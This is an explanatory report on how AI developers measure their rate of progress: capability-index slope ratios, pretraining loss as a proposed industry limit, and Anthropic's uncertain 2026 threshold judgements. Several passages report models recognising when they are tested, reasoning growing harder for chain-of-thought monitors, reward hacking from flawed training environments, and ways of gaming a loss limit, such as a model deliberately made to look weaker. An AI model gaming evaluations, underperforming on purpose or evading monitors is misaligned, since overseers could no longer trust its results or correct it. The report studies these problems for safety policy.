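Nostalgebraist argues that the industry-wide acceleration on the public ECI in 2024 was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then led the frontier for some time. Claude models did not speed up in 2024. Epoch AI's table supports this: the best Claude score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and by about 13 a year from then until Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but in late 2025. Each company therefore doubled its pace once, at different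 times, and the industry is not moving four times as fast as it did in 2023.

In an invented example, two companies both score 130 in mid-2024. Company A then doubles its pace from 8 points a year to 16. Company B continues at 10 points a year until the end of 2025, when A is at 154 and B is at 145, and then doubles its pace to 20. B needs another two and a quarter years to catch up, and until then the industry's best score keeps rising at 16 points a year. When B takes the lead, that rate increases to 20, a ratio of 1.25. An analyst who looked only at the industry's best score would miss B's doubling for more than two years, and one who looked only at B would greatly overstate the change for the industry.

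nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was the same one OpenAI had earlier, from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that coding agents had little to do with it. The timing makes this a serious possibility for late 2025, where METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part. It is a weaker explanation for the autumn of 2026, by which time METR had seen more of the internal evidence and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

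The slope ratio is not enough to tell these causes apart, but the dispute shows when to use each comparison. A company that has promised to act if its own progress doubles should use its own models, including internal ones. A government that wants to know how quickly the most capable AI is improving should use the best model from any company at each date. It should also check each company's trend, to notice if one that is behind speeds up.

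### Steady growth at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate rather than accelerating, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

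Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, sounded different a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International covered on November 29, he described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts can be true, since AI's contribution can be large while weaker progress elsewhere keeps the total pace constant. The contribution might also have grown since the data in the October announcement.

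Google DeepMind's index is separate from Anthropic's, so one company's pace can't be subtracted from the other's. Even their slope ratios could differ because of the benchmarks each company chose. But Google DeepMind, with a steady trend and only Argon above it, is in much the same position as Anthropic was in April, when it had no models after Mythos Preview. If the next few Gemini models rise in parallel with the old trend line, Argon was a jump. If they move further above that line, Google DeepMind's slope has changed too.

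## Using pretraining loss as the underlying measure

The slope ratios in the previous section come from tests of finished models. A developer can also track progress earlier by measuring how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a history of this *pretraining loss*, and their chief scientists disagreed about whether the industry should use it to limit AI development.

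### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate the loss, a tester runs the model on text that the developer kept out of training and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

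loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92. The loss is their average, 0.80, and the perplexity is 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the second token 50% instead of 25%, the loss would fall to 0.63 and the perplexity to 1.88.

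OpenAI publishes "log-perplexity", another name for the loss. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because tokens predicted with high probability can be stored in fewer bits. In principle, the first model could store the four tokens in about 4.6 bits and the second in about 3.6.

### Why loss can seem more basic than a benchmark score

Most benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, so a model can improve for some time before its score changes. Pretraining loss falls as soon as the model assigns the right token a slightly higher probability, which makes it a smoother measure. It also works over a much wider range of ability. Pachocki points out in OpenAI's post that it would make little sense to run GPT-2 or GPT-3 on most modern benchmarks, and that models had largely saturated the older ones by the time of GPT-4.

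Another advantage of pretraining loss is that a developer knows it before reinforcement learning starts. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pachocki goes further and argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from progress in pretraining. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test text, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year.

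Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss. On the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz adds that the maths results may not have come from the lower loss, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. A falling loss is therefore a reason to expect new abilities, but a safety team can't use it to decide which ones to test for.

Some text is impossible to predict with certainty, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. Nobody knows how high this floor is. If it were 0.60 for OpenAI's text, a fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5's level would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while the same fall from 0.76 would remove half. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, with small improvements in loss bringing larger gains in intelligence. So, as with the ECI, equal steps in loss may not be equal steps in capability.

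### OpenAI's proposal

Under the proposal Pachocki published on November 22, 2026, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as the loss falls, partly because models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

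Pachocki's plan did not set a first limit or a date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). He also didn't say who would judge whether a company had kept to a limit (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

He did name a worrying range, a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where he expects further "transformative capabilities". GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761 in November, and an unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732, according to 机器之心. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. These times are rough because the rate comes from less than a year of models, but they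 leave little time for long negotiations over a first limit.

### What the two companies' figures show

OpenAI's series covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026, and Cotra and colleagues found that it fell 7.1 times as fast afterward. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models.

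The sevenfold ratio is so large partly because the earlier loss trend was nearly flat, and it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models started to improve seven times as fast. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with similar losses, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. 机器之心 reports that METR's plausible range for the speed-up in loss was about 4 to 10 times, and that METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI. A slope ratio calculated from losses measures the pace of pretraining, so an analyst can't use it in place of one calculated from an index.

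Part of the flat stretch may also be due to OpenAI changing its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96 under the new one, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a clear improvement instead of almost no change. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out data.

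Kaplan answered with Anthropic's own series on December 4. These are some of the values on his charts, as 机器之心 gives them:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
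| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Mythos Preview to the best unreleased model, it fell by 0.043 a year, more than twice as fast. The strongest released model, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237, so an outsider who knew only about the released models would have seen only about half of the recent fall.

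Each company uses its own text and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The figures of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore don't show that Fable 5.2 predicts text far better.

### A limit that stops the weaker model

Kaplan's main objection is that the loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' AECI scores. Suppose that developers had agreed not to build any model with a loss below 0.89:

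| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Moving the limit to 0.903 would stop both models but still allow o1, which also scored higher than GPT-4.5. No limit on loss could have separated GPT-4o from o1, whose scores differed by more than 15 points.

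Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Improvement also appears outside Anthropic's private benchmarks. On the public ECI, Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, with 90% intervals that do not overlap.

Anthropic's models show a milder version of the same problem. A loss limit of 0.240 would have stopped the unreleased model from August but allowed Opus 5.5, which scored 1.6 points higher on the AECI. That difference is small enough that it could be noise.

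Pachocki had already listed this weakness in his post, where he says that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. This is one reason his limits would include other measurements. Someone who shares his view of pretraining could also argue that GPT-4.5 had more untapped ability than o3 and might have overtaken it after similar reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would then limit a model's potential, which is reasonable, but it would give no protection from what developers can already do with their existing base models.

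Larsen and colleagues, who support a loss limit, think this gap could be serious. They find it plausible that a developer could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. Such a system could probably then build even smarter AI despite the limit. They see this as a reason to add further limits rather than to reject this one.

### Comparing losses between companies

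Companies that share a limit on pretraining loss would need to measure loss the same way. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 240. One company's tokenizer splits the text into 300 tokens, for a loss of 0.80 per token, and the other's splits it into 400, for a loss of 0.60. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.70 would stop only the second company's model.

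Dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. Both models in the example then have a loss of about 0.35 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested this unit when he published a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the same test text. It is close to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

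A developer that measures loss in bits per byte still has to choose which text to use. OpenAI uses code from its own codebase, and a model trained mostly on novels would do badly on that code even if it were excellent at other things. OpenAI acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily make a common test set. It would have to keep the text secret, since a model that had seen the text in training would predict it too well.

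### Making a model look worse than it is

Developers usually have a reason to make their models look good on benchmarks, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make their models look bad. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, and a single zero makes the average loss infinite.

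An auditor would notice that trick at once, but others are harder to classify. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, include changing how the learning rate decays towards the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, and letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. Each could raise the measured loss without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning. A developer might have a good technical reason for some of these changes, so an auditor could not treat every one as cheating.

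Kaplan argues that an index of finished models is harder to manipulate downward than pretraining loss is to manipulate upward. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it. To lower its score on an index like the ECI, the developer would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport the results, which an auditor is more likely to catch.

Larsen and colleagues agree that the loss can be gamed, but they think companies that did so blatantly would probably be caught, and that the industry could then improve the standard. They suggest that technical auditors read the training code and examine the data. The auditors could also give the model extra training to see whether hidden abilities emerge. These audits make a loss limit more practical, but they remove much of the appeal of a single number that anyone can check.

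### What developers would do instead

A company that reached the limit would still want better products. Kaplan expects it would use a smaller, cheaper base model and apply much more reinforcement learning, or even move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage, which the limit would not cover.

Kaplan considers this the more dangerous route. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its users want. He also reports an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same round of later training. Their misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 as the base models became larger and stronger.

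This is weak evidence that stronger pretraining makes models safer. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2, which scored best, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. It may have behaved better because of that. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

However, OpenAI found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. The written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to follow, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. Kaplan accepts these findings but replies that developers can make the monitoring models stronger too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, so it would be risky to limit one stage of training and leave the other unrestricted.

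Developers under a limit could also keep finding better training methods without using them, creating what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If someone leaked or stole the methods, or the industry relaxed the limit, capabilities could quickly return to near their old trend. They point out that nearly every way of slowing AI down has this problem, and that a temporary delay can still be worthwhile. They would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

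### Decisions that the loss can inform

Pretraining loss is most useful inside a company, between pretraining and the later stages of training. If a new base model has a clearly lower loss than its predecessors, the company can tighten security and schedule tests for dangerous skills before reinforcement learning makes those skills easier to use. Anthropic's best unreleased model in November had a loss 0.012 below Fable 5.2's, a gap about as large as the improvement from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Its staff could have treated that as a warning without waiting for an AECI score. A company can also use the loss to track how quickly its pretraining is improving, as long as it keeps the text and the tokenizer the same.

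Pretraining loss could help regulators correct a weakness in existing laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that. Kaplan argues that training methods have improved so quickly that total computing power is now a much worse guide to capability than loss. A regulator could therefore treat a low loss as an additional reason to examine a model, but it would need auditors, because a legal threshold would give developers the same incentive to raise the loss artificially.

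The loss should not be the only basis for an industry-wide limit. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning and combine it with an index of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successors. Larsen and colleagues would make perplexity one part of a larger set of limits. Both positions are compatible with Pachocki's wording, so the practical disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give the loss.

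Pretraining loss is of little use in deciding whether to release a particular model. It doesn't show whether the finished model can attack computer systems or help a novice make a weapon, and it contains no information about safeguards. A company can reasonably start testing earlier because the loss has fallen, but it should not skip tests because the loss has stayed the same. If OpenAI had relied on loss in that way, it would have had no reason to examine o1 more closely than GPT-4o.

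## Judging a measure against a release or deployment threshold

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to apply a threshold even with a suitable measure. The company had an index of finished models, scores from several generations and an outside estimate to compare with its own, but on consecutive days it gave what looked like opposite answers about whether it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress and the estimate was 1.88 times, so the answer depended on details the threshold did not specify.

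### Opposite answers on consecutive days

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 together with Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic estimated that its AECI scores were rising 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Mowshowitz points out on the blog thezvi that 32 of the 100 refits gave a ratio of 2 or more. Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold.

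The next day it told investors that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Together with the system card, they form this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
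| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past; the company might "imminently" meet the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, judging by expected progress |

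Anthropic had reasonable grounds for the answer in the card. Its best estimate was below 2. A model could also meet the policy's threshold by being able to replace all the company's researchers, but that still looked distant. METR tested an early version and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's AI research. In the card, Anthropic also claimed only that using this model inside the company did not double the pace of research. The index could not test a claim that narrow, because a slope ratio reflects every cause of faster progress, and the effect of one model will normally be smaller than the combined effect.

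Mowshowitz objected that a company with a threshold of 2 cannot rule out having crossed it when its interval reaches 2.28, especially days after METR had estimated 1.9 and allowed for a figure as high as 3. He dismissed the model's limitations described in the card as easy to overcome. METR relayed Anthropic's account that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Earlier that month, Mowshowitz had reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR also concluded, from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

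Mowshowitz finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the released model to stay below the threshold of 2. His evidence is that the early version METR tested was better at AI research than the released one. This is weak evidence, because a model can change before release for many reasons.

Zinner notes that the card and the filing can both be right, since the card covers one model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading. A safety team still needs to know which assessment to act on.

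### Best estimate or upper bound

The policy's phrase "observe or expect double the rate of progress" does not specify how confident Anthropic must be. If the test is the best estimate, 1.88, Anthropic had not crossed the threshold of 2. If the test is the upper end of the interval, 2.28, the company should have acted as though it had. If Anthropic had to be confident that the pace had doubled, the test would be the lower end, 1.62, which is well below 2.

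Which end of the interval to compare with the threshold depends on what the company wants to show. A scientist announcing a discovery would use the lower end to avoid claiming too much, but a company that wants to rule out a danger needs the upper end to be below the threshold. In its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the index as a rule-out measure, meaning that if it showed no acceleration, the company could be reasonably sure that AI was not causing one. By November the index could no longer rule out a doubling, so it had stopped working for that purpose. Mowshowitz is right about this, but an interval that includes 2 doesn't establish his claim that current models had already met the threshold.

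The same problem had arisen with the August risk report, where the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. An early warning is most useful in this situation, when the best-informed people think a crossing is possible but less likely than not.

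### Observed or expected progress

An index can lag behind the pace it measures. Suppose a company progresses at 1.7 times its old pace for nine months, then at 2.3 times for three. Its average over the year is (9 × 1.7 + 3 × 2.3) / 12, or 1.85, so a straight line through the whole year would suggest that the pace had not doubled, even though it had been more than double for the last three months. Waiting for the average to reach 2 would delay the decision further.

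Anthropic's policy includes the words "or expect" to prevent that delay. In the November 10 filing, the company based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also disclosed that its internal estimates suggested the pace might increase further. An increase of just over 6% would raise the figure from 1.88 to 2.

However, outsiders cannot check this forecast. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access would not have produced a clear answer.

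Anthropic also separated the two answers, which made the more important one easy to miss. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who read only the safety documents would have concluded that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. A better card would have given the verdict on current models and the forecast side by side.

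### Released or internal models

Counting recent unreleased models had raised the estimated ratio from 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's November 9 verdict was about Mythos 5.2, but the card also included an AECI score for a stronger internal model, which Mowshowitz takes to be the one METR called Model 4.

The pace of a company's research depends on the best model its researchers can use, whether or not customers can buy it. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in October estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. These are rough opinions, but they suggest why it was a mistake to assess only the effect of Mythos 5.2.

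Internal deployment therefore matters most for a pace threshold. Selling Mythos 5.2 to the public would hardly change how fast Anthropic's own staff work, and delaying its sale would not slow them down if they could still use it. A company that wants this threshold to affect its research needs to apply it before giving staff a new model. It should still test for dangerous skills before public release, since customers could misuse those skills whatever the pace of research.

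### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If it is right, then 0.70 of the 0.88 rise above the old pace came from AI and 0.18 from everything else. This gives three ways of comparing the same estimate with a doubling:

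| Comparison | Result at a slope ratio of 1.88 | Slope ratio needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace with the old pace | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| Old pace plus AI's contribution with the old pace | 1 + 0.70 = 1.70 | 2.25 |
| Current pace with the pace Anthropic would have had without AI | 1.88 / 1.18 = 1.60 | 2.67 |

The upper end of Anthropic's interval, 2.28, is above 2.00 and barely above 2.25 but well below 2.67, so the strictest comparison supports the card's verdict. That comparison has some basis in the policy, which compares progress partly with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. But the policy also requires that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. This condition would be almost redundant if the comparison already isolated AI's whole effect, so the looser reading is at least as natural.

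In its April Mythos Preview card, Anthropic made its most detailed case against crediting AI. The slope ratio was then between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The company gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

One of Anthropic's reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up was that people had made the important advances. It interviewed the researchers responsible, who confirmed that AI had not helped them significantly. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits it is also the hardest to support in public because the details are sensitive. Interviews can identify who had a major idea, but are less suited to measuring many small time savings across hundreds of projects. Zinner reports that by August Anthropic was still fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had other causes, but believed its models had been a key factor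 in sustaining the faster trend since then.

Anthropic also argued that the index is backward-looking. Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself, so even if AI had caused the rise in the index, an earlier model must have done so. The logic is sound, but it doesn't rule out that Mythos Preview sped up work on later models. By November, Anthropic had trained several more generations with the help of Mythos Preview and its successors, and their scores had stayed on the steeper line. A company that wants to know whether its safeguards can keep pace also has little need to know which of its models caused the speed-up.

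Another reason was that Anthropic estimated the productivity gains from Mythos Preview would less than double overall progress, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Technical staff reported being about 4 times as productive with the model as without AI (a geometric mean of widely varying answers). Doubling progress would require them to be about 40 times as productive.

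The reasoning is clearer with a simple formula:

progress multiplier = (productivity gain)^ε

Here ε, the *elasticity*, is roughly the percentage rise in the pace of progress from a 1% rise in researchers' output. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double progress, ε is about 0.19. The table compares this with a somewhat higher value:

| Reported productivity gain | Progress multiplier if ε = 0.19 | Progress multiplier if ε = 0.28 |
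|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 12 times | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 40 times | 2.0 | 2.8 |

In April, either value produced an estimate well below 2. With the 12-fold gain that staff reported in October, a moderately higher elasticity is enough for a doubling. But METR considered those reports very weak evidence, because staff answered informal Slack polls with little effort. Other measures also show output rising faster than progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet the company's models were not improving at anything like 8 times the old rate. Anthropic is therefore right to distinguish productivity from progress, but that distinction no longer rules out a doubling.

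Anthropic checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first appeared or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. The company acknowledges some selection bias, because it focused on claims that credited the model. It could have overlooked work that people wrongly credited to themselves. The check is also of limited relevance to the later speed-up, because METR found that AI was contributing mainly as an assistant, not through fully autonomous work.

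These arguments made Anthropic's April conclusion reasonable, but they were much weaker by the autumn, mostly because later models had provided the evidence missing in April. A company that uses such arguments to explain away a rise in its index should therefore set a date after which it will stop relying on each one.

### What it costs to be wrong

A company can act on an uncertain estimate by comparing the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that it has crossed the threshold, M the cost of a missed crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting costs less on average if:

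pM > (1 − p)F, or M / F > (1 − p) / p

If p were 0.32, the right-hand side would be 0.68 / 0.32, or about 2.1, so the company should act if a missed crossing would be more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Probability of having crossed | Act if a missed crossing costs more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 false alarms |
| 20% | 4 false alarms |
| 32% | 2.1 false alarms |
| 50% | 1 false alarm |
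| 70% | 0.4 false alarms |

M is the extra loss compared with acting in time. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, only that half counts.

A missed crossing could do very serious harm. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI might speed up the development of its models so much that the company could not develop and test suitable safeguards in time. The company also did not expect that Claude could safely design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Zinner describes several precautions Anthropic plans to take at the threshold, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. A false alarm would bring some of these precautions forward, and many of them would be worth having anyway. The ratio of M to F for these precautions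 is probably far above 2.1.

A company gives up more by delaying new models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that in late November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the development of its next models, until January, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. It had moved dozens of staff to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* adds that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company would not use it for research on stronger ones. Neither account links these steps to the threshold, but they give an idea of what a company gives up by acting. At 1.9 times the old rate of 13.6 AECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 3 points, or roughly two-thirds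 of the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

The same probability can justify better monitoring but not a long halt to training, so a company should calculate a separate break-even point for each response instead of tying them all to one threshold. It also needs to take the results seriously when they are inconvenient. Anthropic recommends a set of more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

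### Why 32 refits in 100 is not a 32% chance

The share of refits with a ratio of at least 2 cannot be used as p, because it does not measure how likely it is that the pace of progress has really doubled. If Anthropic refitted the index in November as it had in April, each refit used a random 80% of the benchmarks, so the share measures how often a random selection from these benchmarks gives such a ratio.

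Repeating a measurement reveals only the errors that vary between repetitions, so the share of results above a threshold can differ from the probability that the true value is above it. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kilograms too high, and someone who weighs 79 kilograms steps on it 100 times. If the threshold is 80 kilograms, all 100 readings will be above it, at about 81, even though the person's true weight is below it.

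The refits may share several errors of this kind. For example, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, or the assumption about benchmark difficulty may be wrong. Changing that assumption alone moved METR's estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. Correcting these errors could raise or lower the probability.

A more predictable error is that the refits may show only about half the real spread, because their samples overlap. Doubling the spread around 1.88 would put about 40% of the results above 2 instead of 32%. Chance also affects the count. With only 100 refits, another run could easily give 25 or 40 above 2. Running thousands of refits would fix that problem, but not the others.

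Even an exact probability for the slope ratio would differ from the probability of crossing the threshold, because the policy has other conditions. If AI's contribution had to double the pace by itself and METR's 80% estimate was right, the ratio would have to reach 2.25, and very few refits reached that. Counting expected progress would instead make crossing more likely, since a company with a ratio of 1.88 today could be almost certain that its next models would take it past 2.

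A team that needs a probability has to combine the refits with judgement, and should write the judgement down. Suppose it gives its main analysis a 60% chance of being sound, and that analysis implies a 40% chance of a doubling. It gives a 20% chance to an assumption under which a doubling has a 5% chance, and a 20% chance to another under which a doubling has an 80% chance. The overall chance of a doubling is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41. If the team also thinks there is a 70% chance that the policy's other conditions would hold, the probability of a crossing is about 29%, and the break-even ratio is about 2.5. These inputs are invented, but stating inputs like these, rather than only a conclusion, lets other people dispute each one separately.

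### When a staff survey carries the judgement

The slope ratio is at least based on test results. When the tests saturate, a company may ask its staff instead. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that most of the relevant tests had saturated, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

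The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. So even if every employee had chosen it, the risk could still have been substantial.

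Five of the 16 participants initially gave different answers from the rest, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, but Anthropic still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct it.

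METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But following up only the worrying answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. If two of the other 11 employees had also misunderstood the question and underestimated the model, nobody would have found out. The survey's wording could also have influenced people, because the introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

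METR also found a gap in the argument. Even if AI cannot replace researchers, it could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction, which might greatly accelerate progress. The survey was about replacement, so its results could not rule this out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied mainly on evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic's own evidence was not enough to support it. Evidence from public use also comes too late for a release decision. When Anthropic sent METR its supplementary evidence on March 6, Anthropic staff had already been using the stronger Mythos Preview for ten days, and the review did not cover that model.

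Surveys did not become more reliable for later models. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened before, but it did not hold those discussions this time. Its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement, relying on conversations with employees and observations of their work. By August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

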